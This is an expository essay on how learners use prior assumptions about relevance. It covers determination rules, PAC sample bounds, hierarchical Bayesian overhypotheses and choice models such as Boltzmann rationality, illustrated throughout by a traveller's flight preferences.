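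A feature can also matter only past a threshold. Suppose Ana is indifferent to the length of a layover up to three hours and refuses anything longer. Length is logically relevant, even though she doesn't care whether a layover lasts one hour or two. Its statistical relevance depends on what the airlines offer. If layovers of one, two, three and four hours are equally common, its statistical relevance is 0.375. If only 2% of offers have a four-hour layover and the rest are shorter, it falls to 0.04, and if no offer so far has had one, it is zero. The statistic measures how much a feature helps to predict the next ordinary booking. A program that might someday book Ana a nine-hour layover needs the logical definition.

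Neither of these preferences fits a common kind of reward function, which adds up points for separate features. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a paper on robots that learn tasks from people, uses this design, in which the robot multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. If seat and time are separate features, a window seat gets the same points at midnight as at noon. If the length of the layover is a single feature, the fourth hour subtracts as many points as the second. The designer can fix this by adding features for "window by day or aisle by night" and "layover longer than three hours", but only if they already know roughly what Ana wants.

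### Writing the bias in logic

In 1987, Russell and the computer scientist Benjamin Grosof proposed writing a learner's inductive bias as sentences of logic. *Declarative Bias* (Russell and Grosof, 1990) shows that committing to a set of hypotheses is equivalent to believing a sentence, which in the simplest case states that at least one hypothesis in the set is true. Each observation contradicts some of the hypotheses. Once all the remaining ones agree about a new case, the learner can deduce the prediction from the bias and the data. *A Sketch of Autonomous Learning using Declarative Bias* (Russell and Grosof, 1990) adds an earlier step, in which the learner derives the bias from what it already knows about the subject.

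For Ana's seats, the bias might be "seat and time of day determine her answer". This allows 16 rules, because each of the four combinations of seat and time can get a yes or a no. When she accepts a window seat by day, the program can deduce that she will accept every window seat by day, and eight rules remain. After one observation of each of the other three combinations, only one rule remains.

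If the programmer had written "the seat determines her answer", there would have been only four possible rules. After the same first observation, the program would have deduced that she also wants a window at night. If she then refused a window at night, she would contradict every rule the program had left. *Shift of Bias As Non-Monotonic Reasoning* (Grosof and Russell, 1990) deals with this by writing the bias as defaults, which are assumptions that the program holds until observations contradict them. The program can then weaken its bias, for example by allowing rules that also depend on the time of day.

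Another advantage of an explicit bias is that people can read it and ask where it came from. Meta-DENDRAL was a program that learned rules about chemical compounds. Russell and Grosof showed how to derive part of its bias, the vocabulary it used to describe examples, from basic chemistry. Nobody has a theory of travellers as reliable as basic chemistry, so a designer who wants to derive Ana's relevant features this way has much less to start from.

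### How many examples relevance saves

The usual way to measure such savings is "probably approximately correct" or PAC learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner gets random examples and should, with high probability, end up with a rule that is nearly right. Let *H* be the set of rules it considers and |*H*| their number. Let ε be the share of wrong answers we can tolerate and δ the tolerable chance that the learner fails to do that well. The number of examples *m* that is enough follows in four steps:

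1. Call a rule bad if it gives the wrong answer in more than a share ε of cases.
2. A bad rule agrees with one random example with a probability below 1 − ε, so it agrees with all *m* with a probability below (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most exp(−ε*m*).
3. There are at most |*H*| bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is at most |*H*| exp(−ε*m*).
4. This is no more than δ if *m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)).

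With that many examples, a learner can pick any rule that fits them all. The argument holds if the true rule is in *H* and the examples come independently from the same source as the cases the learner will face later.

Suppose each option has 20 yes-or-no features, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. The features can combine in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways, and a rule can answer yes or no to each combination.

| What the learner assumes | Number of rules | Examples that suffice |
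|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2^1,048,576 | about 7.3 million |
| Ten known features suffice | 2^1,024 | 7,128 |
| Some unknown three features suffice | at most 291,840 | 156 |
| Three known features suffice | 256 | 86 |

A learner that assumes nothing is just memorizing, and the bound requires about seven examples for every possible combination of feature values. If three known features suffice, the learner has only eight combinations to learn and so 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If it doesn't know which three, it must consider 256 rules for each of the 1,140 ways to choose them, but the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. Telling the learner which three features matter therefore reduces the number of examples required by only 70. Even with 1,000 features to choose from, 275 examples would be enough. Most of the reduction comes from assuming that few features matter, and much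 less from knowing which ones.

Beretta, Harms and Koch (2025), in *Feature Selection and Junta Testing are Statistically Equivalent*, worked out how many examples a learner needs, up to a constant factor, just to find *k* relevant features among *n*:

(1/ε) (√(2^*k* ln *N*) + ln *N*), where *N* is the number of ways to choose *k* features from *n*

They proved that no method can do better than the obvious one, which is to go through every set of *k* features and discard a set if two examples match on all of its features but have different outcomes. Such a pair shows that the set doesn't determine the outcome. For example, if Ana accepts a window seat by day and refuses one by night, the seat alone doesn't determine her choice. The same method, with the same number of examples, tests whether *k* features suffice, so a learner can check this assumption against data.

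Beretta and colleagues count a set of features as correct if some rule using only those features is nearly right on the kind of cases the learner has been sampling. This limits the check in Ana's case, because if all the learner's examples are flights like the ones in her record, "stops" and "departure time" each count as correct.

Computing time can be a greater obstacle than the supply of examples. A computer can check 1,140 sets almost instantly. If ten of 1,000 features mattered, fewer than 8,000 examples would suffice by the same bound, but there would be about 2.6 × 10²³ sets to check. *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025) reports algorithms that take roughly *n*^(0.6*k*) steps when examples are drawn uniformly at random, which is still about 10¹⁸ steps for *n* = 1,000 and *k* = 10.

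A learner that can assume few features matter also needs fewer examples when people's choices are noisy. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, studied a learner that sees *n* comparisons between pairs of options and estimates a weight for each of *d* features. If every feature may matter, the best achievable error shrinks in proportion to *d*/*n*. If only *k* features have nonzero weights, it shrinks in proportion to (*k*/*n*) log(*d*/*k*). With three relevant features out of 1,000, the second quantity is about 57 times smaller, ignoring constant factors. The ideal estimator would again have to search through all sets of *k* features, but a practical one that penalizes the total size of the weights comes close under further assumptions about the data. Methods of this kind also predicted human choices between language models' answers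 better than standard methods did.

Yao and colleagues measure error on the same pairs of options that the learner saw. In Ana's record, every pair differed in both stops and time, so a learner that swapped the weights of these two features would have no error by this measure. The paper's proof for the ideal estimator assumes that no small group of features is perfectly confounded, which is reasonable for a theorem but excludes data like Ana's.

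### When many features matter

Russell (1988) showed in *Tree-Structured Bias* that when no short list of relevant features exists, knowing how the features combine can help just as much as such a list would. Suppose that comfort and convenience determine whether Ana accepts a flight, that seat and legroom determine comfort, and that stops and departure time determine convenience. These dependencies form a tree with her answer at the root and the observable features at the leaves. The learner never observes comfort or convenience directly. The tree implies that the four features determine her answer, but it also excludes many rules that would be possible if the learner knew only that.

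A tree with all 20 features at its leaves and two branches at every fork has 19 forks. Each fork can combine its two inputs in 16 ways, so there are at most 16¹⁹ = 2⁷⁶ rules instead of 2^1,048,576. The PAC bound falls from 7.3 million examples to 557, even though all 20 features may matter. More generally, Russell proved that a tree can reduce the number of rules from doubly exponential in the number of features to singly exponential, but the tree has to be correct. Ana's departure time, for example, might affect both how convenient a flight is and which seat is comfortable, and then it would belong on two branches.

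Mahadevan and Tadepalli (1994), in *Quantifying Prior Determination Knowledge Using the PAC Learning Model*, warn that needing few examples doesn't guarantee fast computation here either. They connect learning such a tree from random examples to apparently hard problems in cryptography, such as breaking the RSA cipher. The difficulty disappears if the learner can choose its own cases and ask for the answer to each. A program by Tadepalli that did this reached almost 100% accuracy on rules with trees of a few dozen nodes, while a standard program without the tree never got above 75% on the same data.

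### Which determination rules help

Mahadevan and Tadepalli mainly asked which kinds of determination rule make learning feasible, meaning that the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the length of a case's description. In their running example, nationality determines language, so the learner has to learn which languages go with each nationality rather than with each person. If there are *c* nationalities and *l* languages, the bound on the number of examples becomes (1/ε)(*cl* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)), which doesn't depend on the number of people.

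Small changes in wording have large effects once people can have several nationalities and languages:

- **People who share a nationality speak exactly the same languages.** This makes learning feasible, but it is absurdly strong. One person with Italian and American nationality would force all Italians and all Americans to speak the same languages.
- **People with exactly the same set of nationalities speak the same languages.** This is more believable, but the learner may need a separate entry for every combination of nationalities, so the number of examples can grow exponentially with *c*.
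- **Each nationality has a set of languages, and people speak those of all their nationalities.** This is believable and feasible, with the same bound as the strong version.
- **People who share a nationality share at least one language.** This is useless for the purpose. Even if everyone had the same nationality and spoke one common language, each person could speak any combination of the others.

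By the same argument, assuming that travellers of the same type share at least one preference would hardly reduce the number of examples needed, though a designer might think that assumption safe.

They also proved that rules with exceptions can work. But the number of exceptions can grow at most polynomially with the length of a case's description, while the number of possible cases grows exponentially, so exceptions must become a vanishing share of cases as descriptions get longer. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a rule that fails for one traveller in twenty however long the descriptions get.

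### Learning the wrong thing just as fast

A false claim about relevance can lower the PAC bound on the number of examples as much as a true one. A learner that starts from the claim that only stops matter to Ana has four rules to choose from, as does one that starts from the rival claim that only departure time matters, so 44 examples are enough for either. If the examples are all like her record, both learners will fit them perfectly and have the same guarantee of at most 10% error with 95% probability, yet they will book different flights for her fourth trip. Both guarantees hold, because they cover only cases like the examples, and the fourth trip isn't one. A learner without either claim would need millions of examples, but it would not make a confident prediction about a kind of flight it had never seen.

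If the examples include a flight on which the two claims disagree, one learner will have no rules left that fit the examples, and its programmer will notice. The dangerous mistakes are therefore claims that pick out a feature confounded with the one that matters. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyses how training can make such a mistake worse. It models the learned reward as a mixture, *r* = α*q* + (1 − α)*s*, where *q* is what people really accept and *s* is a spurious feature that happened to earn reward in the data. Training multiplies the probability of each option by exp(*r*/λ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A small λ means strong optimization.

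Suppose now that Ana really wants nonstop flights. Let *q* be 1 for nonstop flights and *s* be 1 for morning flights, with α = 0.3 and λ = 0.1. The reward fits her record perfectly, because every flight she took scores 1 and every flight she passed over scores 0. On the fourth trip, the nonstop evening flight scores 0.3 and the one-stop morning flight scores 0.7. A program that began by choosing between them at random now picks the morning flight about 55 times as often as the evening one, and the share of its choices that Ana would accept drops from 50% to under 2%.

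### Learning what is relevant

A learner's first bias can't come from experience, and Mahadevan and Tadepalli extend this point to feasibility. If a preference is feasible to learn only with some prior knowledge, the learner can't feasibly acquire that knowledge from examples alone, because it could then use the knowledge to learn the preference, having started without any. The same limit applies if a person supplies the knowledge in words, because identifying one function in too large a set takes too many bits in any form.

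A learner can still start with a weaker assumption and use examples to reach a stronger one. In Mahadevan and Tadepalli's example, a learner knows only that some attribute determines language, and discovers from examples that the attribute is nationality. For Ana, the corresponding assumption is that three of the 20 features are enough to determine her preferences, without specifying which three. Learning under this assumption takes only 156 examples. But Ana has made only three choices, so most of the examples would have to come from other travellers, and the learner would have to assume something about how their preferences resemble hers.

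## Learned expectations about how preferences vary

Other travellers' choices can help predict Ana's in two ways. They may show what travellers generally want, for example that most fly nonstop when they can. They may also show how travellers vary. Perhaps each traveller is consistent about stops, with some always flying nonstop and others always breaking the journey, while hardly anyone is consistent about departure time. A learner that knew only how travellers vary couldn't predict Ana's first choice, but it would know how much to infer from that choice.

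### Averaging over travellers

The premise "she either always takes the flight with fewer stops or never does" needed support from outside Ana's own record. Davies's uniformity measures how much support other travellers give it. Let *F* be the traveller who makes a choice and *G* be whether that traveller takes the nonstop flight. With *p* travellers on record, Davies defines

*U*(*G* | *F*) = (1/*p*) Σ *w*ᵢ Pr(*G*(*x*) = *G*(*y*) | *x* and *y* are both choices by traveller *i*)

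The weights *w*ᵢ account for some travellers' records being better samples than others. If we know nothing about how good the samples are, the weights all equal 1. A uniformity of 1 means every traveller is perfectly consistent, which is strict determination.

The average is over travellers for the same reason that the castaway averaged over species of bird. If one erratic consultant makes nine-tenths of a company's bookings, nearly all same-customer pairs are the consultant's, because the number of pairs a customer contributes grows with the square of their bookings. Ana is a new customer, so the consultant should count no more than any other traveller in predictions about her. The consultant should dominate if the company instead wants to predict whether a random pair of bookings by the same customer will match.

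Davies did not specify how to set the weights. We can learn more about a traveller's consistency from 50 bookings than from two, and nothing from one. A model that psychologists developed later determines the weights as a by-product.

### Bags of marbles

In an example from Goodman, someone looks into several bags of marbles from a stack and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white ones. If they then draw one black marble from a new bag, they can reasonably conclude that the rest of that bag is black too. What justifies the conclusion is their belief that each bag in the stack is uniform in colour. This belief is an overhypothesis, which means general knowledge that determines which specific hypotheses are plausible.

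Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, showed how a learner could acquire such a belief from the marbles themselves. Their model has three levels:

1. Each bag has its own proportions of colours, and the marbles are random draws from it.
2. Two quantities describe the whole stack. β gives the proportions of colours across all the bags, and α describes how mixed the individual bags are. If α is small, each bag is close to a single colour. If α is large, each bag has roughly the same mixture as the stack.
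3. A prior on α and β, which the modeller fixes in advance, makes every β equally likely and gives α an average of 1.

Bags get their proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard probability distribution over proportions. Suppose there are two colours, β is the share of black, and we know both α and β. If *m* of the *n* marbles drawn so far from a bag are black, the probability that the next one is black is

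(αβ + *m*) / (α + *n*)

This is what we would get if we counted α imaginary marbles, a share β of them black, along with the real ones. When α is 0.2, we add only a fifth of an imaginary marble, so a single real marble counts for more.

The learner doesn't know α, but it can infer α using Bayes' rule. If β is 0.5, two marbles from the same bag match with probability 0.92 when α is 0.2 and 0.55 when α is 10. Each matching pair from a new bag therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the smaller value by about 1.7. Five matching pairs multiply the odds by 13, and ten by 180.

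Drawing one marble from each of many bags doesn't help a learner estimate α, because both values of α make those draws equally likely. Kemp and colleagues simulated a learner that could draw 64 marbles from uniform bags, and found that it learned most about uniformity from two marbles in each of 32 bags. With 32 marbles from each of two bags, it was sure about those two but not about bags in general. With one marble from each of 64 bags, its estimate of α stayed at the prior. This settles the weights that Davies left open, since a bag with one marble doesn't affect the estimate of α, and each further marble from a bag already known to be uniform adds less.

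A learner can also be surer about bags in general than about any particular bag. In another simulation, Kemp and colleagues drew pairs from 32 bags, of which 22 were mixed, five were white and five were black. The learner became fairly certain of α and β but remained unsure what any single bag contained. The online tutorial *Hierarchical models* calls this "the blessing of abstraction". A booking company with two bookings from each customer might similarly know quite well how travellers vary without knowing what any one of them wants.

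### The Barratos

People already generalize as though they had separate values of α for different properties. In *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) asked 46 students to imagine exploring an unfamiliar island and meeting a brown-skinned, obese man from a tribe called the Barratos. The students estimated what percentage of Barratos men were brown and what percentage were obese. They answered similar questions about a blue bird and about a rare element that conducts electricity. Some students read about one example of each kind, some about three and some about twenty, and the examples of each kind were all alike.

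Given one brown man, students most often estimated that 100% of the men were brown, and they were just as ready to generalize about the element from one sample. They were more cautious about obesity, even after twenty obese men. The number of men in the sample clearly affected their estimates of obesity but not of skin colour. When explaining their estimates, 31 students said that members of a tribe are alike in skin colour, and 31 said that people vary in obesity. On all six questions, students who thought the group was uniform gave higher estimates than those who thought it varied.

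Kemp and colleagues reproduced this pattern by treating tribes as bags. They gave their model data on 20 tribes with 20 members each. Everyone in a tribe had the same skin colour, brown in half the tribes and white in the rest, while 10% to 40% of each tribe were obese. The model inferred a small α for skin colour and a large one for obesity. Given one brown, obese member of a new tribe, it estimated that 99% of the tribe were brown but that most were not obese.

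For comparison, Kemp and colleagues ran a model with α fixed at 1 and β at 0.5, the averages under the prior. It gave 75% for both properties, as the formula above does after one observation. It would have given the same answer whatever the 20 earlier tribes had been like, because a fixed prior, unlike a learned overhypothesis, doesn't change with experience of other tribes. They made up the 20 tribes, so their result shows that experience of this kind would be enough to produce the students' answers, but not that the students had learned from such experience.

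### Ana among other travellers

Each traveller now corresponds to a bag and each choice to a marble. Suppose a booking program has records of many travellers and infers that α is 0.2 for stops and 10 for departure time, with β at 0.5 for both. Travellers choose the nonstop flight half the time and the morning flight half the time, so the average traveller's taste doesn't help predict Ana's. The table below gives the probability that she will make the same choice again on a feature, for these two values of α and two others.

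| α | Travellers who go the same way at least 95% of the time | After one choice | After three matching choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict determination) | All | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 (stops) | About 75% | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 1 | About 29% | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 10 (departure time) | Almost none | 0.55 | 0.62 |

When β is 0.5, the column for one choice also shows uniformity as Davies defined it, because it gives the average probability that two choices by the same traveller match.

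On her fourth trip, Ana has to choose between a nonstop evening flight and a one-stop morning flight. Based on her three earlier choices, the odds are 31 to 1 that she will pick nonstop over one-stop, but only 8 to 5 that she will pick morning over evening. Together, these give odds of about 19 to 1 for the nonstop evening flight. This calculation treats her as picking the stops and the time separately, whatever was on offer, and a more careful one would need an assumption about how preferences produce choices. Either way, the prediction comes entirely from the difference between the two values of α, because her past choices still confound the two features. If α were the same for both, the odds would be even.

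The program can learn that difference from the other travellers only if their choices separated the features. If they had all been choosing between nonstop morning flights and one-stop evening flights, each would have been equally consistent about both features, and the two estimates of α would be the same. Even with data from a million such customers, the program would be no better able to separate the features than it was with Ana's choices alone.

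### How an overhypothesis differs from a determination rule

"Each bag is uniform in colour" is both an overhypothesis, with α equal to zero, and a determination rule, because the bag determines the colour of its marbles. But many overhypotheses are not determination rules. Someone who learns that about a quarter of the marbles in every bag are black knows something useful about the next bag, although the bag doesn't determine any marble's colour. A single mixed bag would also refute the strict rule, but it would only slightly raise a learner's estimate of α.

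Different overhypotheses can fit the same bags. After opening a few bags of white marbles and a few of black, a learner might conclude that every bag holds marbles of only one color, or that every bag is either all white or all black. If a green marble then comes out of the next bag, a learner with the first belief will expect the rest to be green, while a learner with the second will have no idea what to expect. Kemp and colleagues got the first kind of generalization by giving the model more possible values than occur in its training data. Similarly, for a booking program to handle Ana's first overnight flight, its designer would have to include "overnight" as a possible departure time before anyone has chosen it.

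An overhypothesis differs from a fixed prior less in the mathematics than in practice. Kemp and colleagues point out that an ordinary Bayesian model could make the same predictions if its designer gave it the right prior over all the bags at once. That prior would be very complicated to write down directly, because it would have to specify how the contents of each bag are related to those of every other. With the extra level, the designer writes two simple distributions, one for α and one for β, and these determine the complicated prior.

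### Do children learn this way?

The best evidence that people learn overhypotheses comes from experiments in which training led children to acquire one earlier than usual. By about age two, children extend a new object's name to things of the same shape rather than the same colour or texture. Kemp and colleagues describe an experiment in which Linda Smith and others taught 17-month-olds names for four unfamiliar categories, with two objects in each. The two objects matched in shape and differed in everything else. After eight weeks, the children saw an object from a new category and had to pick another of the same kind. They chose the one with the same shape 70% of the time, although untrained children don't normally do this even at 19 months. They also learned more new words outside the laboratory. Kemp and colleagues' model also came to favour shape when trained on the same eight objects.

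Children also have to learn how much people's preferences differ. In 1997, Repacholi and Gopnik let infants taste raw broccoli and goldfish-shaped crackers, and most preferred the crackers. An experimenter then acted delighted by the broccoli and disgusted by the crackers, held out her hand and asked for some. Among the infants who gave her anything, 69% of the 18-month-olds offered broccoli, but the 14-month-olds mostly gave her what they liked themselves, and only one of eight offered broccoli.

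*The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas et al., 2014) explains this shift as a rational change of overhypothesis. It compares two models a child might hold: a simple one in which everyone has the same preferences, and a flexible one in which each person's preferences are drawn from a common distribution. The flexible model is a version of the mixed multinomial logit, which economists have used for decades to predict consumers' choices of cars, telephone services and refrigerators. It spreads its probability over more possible observations, so it assigns less to the ones that occur when everyone's tastes are similar. A child who has mostly seen a family with similar tastes should therefore start with the simple model. The flexible model becomes more probable as small but reliable differences accumulate.

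In simulations, this produced a shift like the one between 14 and 18 months. But when the two models started out equally probable, the simulated child became more likely to offer crackers at first and less likely later, and Repacholi and Gopnik's results show no such early rise. Giving the simple model a prior probability of 90% brought the predictions closer to the data, but then the explanation depends partly on a prior that the researchers chose.

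If this account is right, showing younger infants that people's tastes differ should speed up the change. Doan, Denison and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to reason about desires*, tested this with 40 infants between 14 and 17 months who had failed to give an experimenter the food she liked. Half of them watched two adults like different toys, and the other half watched two adults like the same toys. Right after training, 7 of 20 infants in each group gave the experimenter the food she preferred. The next day, 15 of 20 did so in the group that had seen different tastes, compared with 7 of 20 in the other group. In a second experiment, the experimenter liked the same food as the infant, and 13 of 20 infants gave her that food. This makes it less likely that the infants had merely learned to hand over the food they didn't prefer themselves.

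This weakly supports the account, because the groups were small and nobody had predicted that the effect would appear only on the second day. Doan and colleagues suggest that the first test may have served as extra training, or that the infants may have needed sleep to absorb what they had learned, and they call for a replication. They also note that infants who hand over crackers might think that crackers are simply better, rather than that everyone has the same tastes.

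In *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?*, Liu and Sun (2018) repeatedly showed 13-month-olds an actor choosing one object over another. The infants later looked longer when this actor preferred the other object, which suggests surprise, but they did not carry the preference over to a new actor. If infants of this age assumed that everyone has the same preferences, the new actor should have surprised them too. Looking at an event and handing over food are different tasks, and infants may treat an adult's taste in objects differently from their own taste in snacks. Still, it is not safe to say that infants begin by assuming that everyone has the same preferences. The evidence for learned overhypotheses is better for shape than for preferences.

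### Priors about priors

One objection is that this moves the problem up a level. The learner gets its expectations about Ana from α and β, and its expectations about α and β from a further prior. If that prior also has to be learned, learning it requires another prior, and so on without end.

Kemp and colleagues accept that the regress has to stop at something the learner is given. They hope the prior at the top can be "simple enough to be unobjectionable", and say their model's predictions don't depend much on the average they chose for α. The odds above show why. A learner that starts out 99 to 1 in favour of α being 10 rather than 0.2 is almost sure that travellers are erratic about stops. But after seeing ten travellers each make the same choice twice, it slightly favours 0.2, and after twenty it favours 0.2 by more than 300 to 1. Learners that disagreed at the start end up agreeing,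 provided none of them gave the right answer a probability of zero.

I think this is a good answer as far as α is concerned, but α isn't the only thing the learner starts with.

 

The model is also given which marbles came from the same bag, which properties to record, and the fact that the new bag belongs to the same stack. Knowing which items belong together matters in practice. Smith and her co-workers trained another group of children on the same objects without naming them, and these children didn't extend the preference for shape to new categories, although Kemp and colleagues' model predicts that they should have. Kemp and colleagues suggest that, without names, the children may not have seen that each pair formed a category.

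The choice of properties raises Goodman's "grue" puzzle again, because travellers who have been consistent about stops so far have been equally consistent about the property "nonstop until New Year, one-stop afterwards". With the hierarchy, the learner still needs initial assumptions, but they are weaker and easier to correct.

### When Ana is unlike the others

Suppose that Ana is one of the few travellers who always want to leave in the morning and don't care about stops. The program has given odds of 19 to 1 that she will take the nonstop evening flight, so it books the wrong flight, with more confidence than it could have had from her record alone. If she makes the fourth choice herself and takes the one-stop morning flight, the program will still put the odds at about 1.6 to 1 that she would take the nonstop evening flight next time. After a second such choice, it will rate the morning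 flight as more likely.

What most people want can also mislead a learner, and α determines how quickly the learner corrects its predictions. Suppose 95% of seat choices are for the window, but Ana always wants the aisle. If α is 0.2, a single aisle choice raises the predicted probability of another to 0.84. If α is 10, she has to choose the aisle ten times in a row before that probability exceeds 0.5.

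People make mistakes of this kind about groups they don't know well. Quattrone and Jones showed students at Princeton and Rutgers a video of a student making a choice, such as whether to listen to rock or classical music, and asked how 100 others from the same university had chosen. Students generalized more from one person's choice when that person was from the other university. Nisbett and colleagues found a difference of similar size, though statistically weak, with 115 Michigan students judging Michigan and Ohio State. At the researchers' request, some of these students first listed a university's most common majors and its main ethnic and religious backgrounds. They then generalized more, mostly about their own university, although the lists contained no evidence about music. A designer who sets α by hand for customers unlike themselves could easily make the same mistake.

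One remedy is to let the learner sort people into kinds, each with its own α and β. Kemp and colleagues built such a model to explain why children generalize names for solid objects by shape and names for substances by material. They gave it no information about which categories belonged together or how many kinds there were. It found two kinds from two examples of each of four categories, then matched a new solid thing by shape and a new non-solid one by material. A booking program might learn that people who travel for work are consistent about departure time and that people on holiday are not.

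This works when there are other people like Ana and something in the data distinguishes them, as solidity did for the objects. The model's prior favours a small number of kinds. After 1,000 travellers, it assigns a probability of only about 1 in 2,000 to the next one belonging to a new kind, and Ana's three confounded choices do little to raise it. If she flies in the morning because she has to collect her daughter from school, and the database doesn't record that, the program will treat her like everyone else.

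## Assumptions about how choices reflect preferences

A determination rule about Ana connects the features of a flight directly with the flight she takes, so a program can use it to predict her choices without representing what she wants. A program that books flights for her should learn from her choices without copying her mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong flight. To do this, it needs a choice model, which is an assumption about how preferences produce observed choices, including mistakes. The model also has to cover how each choice came about, because the same three flights can be strong evidence of her preferences or no evidence, depending on who picked them and from which options.

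### Where the examples came from

Suppose an airline's timetable has four nonstop flights and ten morning flights, and three flights are both. A booking program gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that any nonstop flight would suit Ana and that any morning flight would. It asks her for three examples. She picks each one at random from all the flights that would suit her, with repeats allowed, and every example turns out to be a nonstop morning flight. The program can then reason as follows:

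1. If she wants nonstop flights, she was picking from four, so these three examples had a probability of (1/4)³, or 1 in 64.
2. If she wants morning flights, she was picking from ten, so they had a probability of (1/10)³, or 1 in 1,000.
3. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of these probabilities, which is (10/4)³, or about 16 to 1 in favour of nonstop flights.

Under what psychologists call the size principle, each example that fits two hypotheses favours the one that covers fewer cases, by a factor equal to the ratio of their sizes. If any morning flight would suit Ana, there is less than a 3% chance that all three of her examples would also be nonstop, whereas if any nonstop flight would suit her, there is a 42% chance that all three would leave in the morning.

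Now suppose the program itself picks three flights from the timetable and asks Ana whether each would suit her. All three happen to be nonstop morning flights, and she says yes to each. Both hypotheses predicted these answers with certainty, so the ratio is 1 and the program has learned nothing about which is true.

Ana's real record resembles the second case. Someone else's schedule determined the two flights she was offered, and she would have taken the nonstop morning flight under either hypothesis. A program that treated her record as three free choices would assign 16-to-1 odds that she wants nonstop flights, only because the airline runs few of them. If there were ten nonstop flights and four in the morning, the same choices would lead it to conclude that she wants morning flights.

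People don't reliably make this distinction either. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when he made it explicit that the examples came from the set in question, but they still didn't follow it consistently.

### Choosing and teaching

Ana might also pick examples in order to be helpful. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing* (2016), give the example of someone teaching the concept "even number". The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are equally likely as random draws, but a good teacher would avoid {2, 2, 2}, because a beginner might conclude that "even number" means the number 2. In their model, a teacher who wants to convey a reward function *R* chooses a demonstration *d* with a probability proportional to

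P(*R* | *d*)^α

Here P(*R* | *d*) is the probability an observer would assign to *R* after seeing *d*, if the observer thought the demonstrator was simply doing the task. When α is zero, the teacher picks a demonstration at random, and as α grows, the teacher becomes more likely to pick the most informative one.

To test the model, Ho and colleagues asked 60 people to cross a grid of coloured tiles. Participants knew which of the three colours were safe and which lost them two points. Some only had to earn points. Others also knew that another person would watch their path and then use what they had learned on a different grid. These teachers made detours over several safe colours and looped back over tiles they had already crossed, averaging 1.38 revisits, compared with 0.10 for the others. A standard learning algorithm that did not account for teaching still inferred the colours' values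 more accurately from the teachers' paths than from the others'.

A learner that allows for teaching infers more from the same choice. Suppose Ana can choose from all four kinds of flight at the same price. The table shows how likely she is to take the nonstop morning flight, with α set to 1 for the teacher.

| What Ana wants | If she is merely choosing | If she is teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Few stops; time is irrelevant | 1/2 | 1/5 |
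| Mornings; stops are irrelevant | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If Ana cared only about stops and wanted to make this clear, she would usually take the nonstop evening flight, because that choice wouldn't suggest that she likes mornings. So if she takes the nonstop morning flight, a learner that assumes she is teaching it will be 71% sure that she wants both a nonstop flight and a morning departure, compared with 50% for a learner that assumes she is just choosing a flight, given equal priors. If she actually cares only about stops and picked the departure time at random, the first learner has mistaken a random choice for a deliberate signal.

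Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse to mistake a chooser for a teacher or a teacher for a chooser. They considered any situation in which the person and the learner share the same payoff, and proved that the four combinations rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. The person is teaching, and the learner expects teaching.
2. The person is teaching, and the learner expects mere choosing.
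3. The person is merely choosing, and the learner expects that.
4. The person is merely choosing, and the learner expects teaching.

The proof has three steps. First, when the person is teaching, a learner that expects teaching does best, because it is the best response to such a person. Second, a learner that expects mere choosing does at least as well with a teacher as with a mere chooser, because this model defines a teacher as someone who improves that learner's results. Third, when the person is merely choosing, the learner that expects this does best. Mistaking a teacher for a chooser is therefore never worse than mistaking a chooser for a teacher.

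When tested on the paths that real people took across the coloured tiles, the learner that assumed people were simply choosing was slightly more accurate than the one that assumed they were teaching, even when they were trying to teach, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Part of the reason is that only 70% of the people in the teaching group fitted the teaching model better than the ordinary one. But when Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the learner that assumed teaching still did better, so real teachers must differ from the model in other ways too.

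Milli and Dragan prove that a model of people can predict their behaviour better and yet be worse for inferring their goals. In their example, one model gives the observed behaviour four times the probability that another does, but gives the true goals a probability of only 0.125, against 0.148 for the other. The first model predicts better because it more accurately estimates how often people with one particular goal take an action that nobody else takes. That action reveals the goal under either model, so a better estimate of its frequency doesn't improve the inference.

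Ho, Cushman and colleagues point out that teaching by demonstration depends on a shared understanding that the actor means to convey something. Ana booked her three flights without knowing that a program would learn from them, so the program should treat her bookings simply as choices, not as attempts to teach it.

### Noisy choices

The usual model of someone who is merely choosing makes better options more likely but not certain. Let *u*(*x*) be the score that the person's reward function gives to option *x*. The probability that the person chooses *x* is

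P(*x*) = exp(β*u*(*x*)) / Σ exp(β*u*(*y*))

where the sum covers every option *y* on the menu. If β is zero, the person chooses at random. If β is very large, they almost always take the best option. With two options, only the scaled difference β(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)) matters.

AI researchers call this model Boltzmann rationality. According to *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), it is the most common model of human feedback in reward learning, and it accounts for people making more mistakes when two options are close in value. It is also standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and developers infer a reward function from the comparisons and use it to train the language model.

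Suppose that, for Ana, "cares about stops" gives one point to a nonstop flight, "cares about time" gives one point to a morning flight, and β is 2. The scaled difference is then 2 in every row of this table.

| Ana's choice | Probability if she cares about stops | Probability if she cares about time | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonstop morning over one-stop evening | 0.88 | 0.88 | None |
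| Nonstop evening over one-stop morning | 0.88 | 0.12 | 7.4 times higher for stops |
| One-stop morning over nonstop evening | 0.12 | 0.88 | 7.4 times higher for time |

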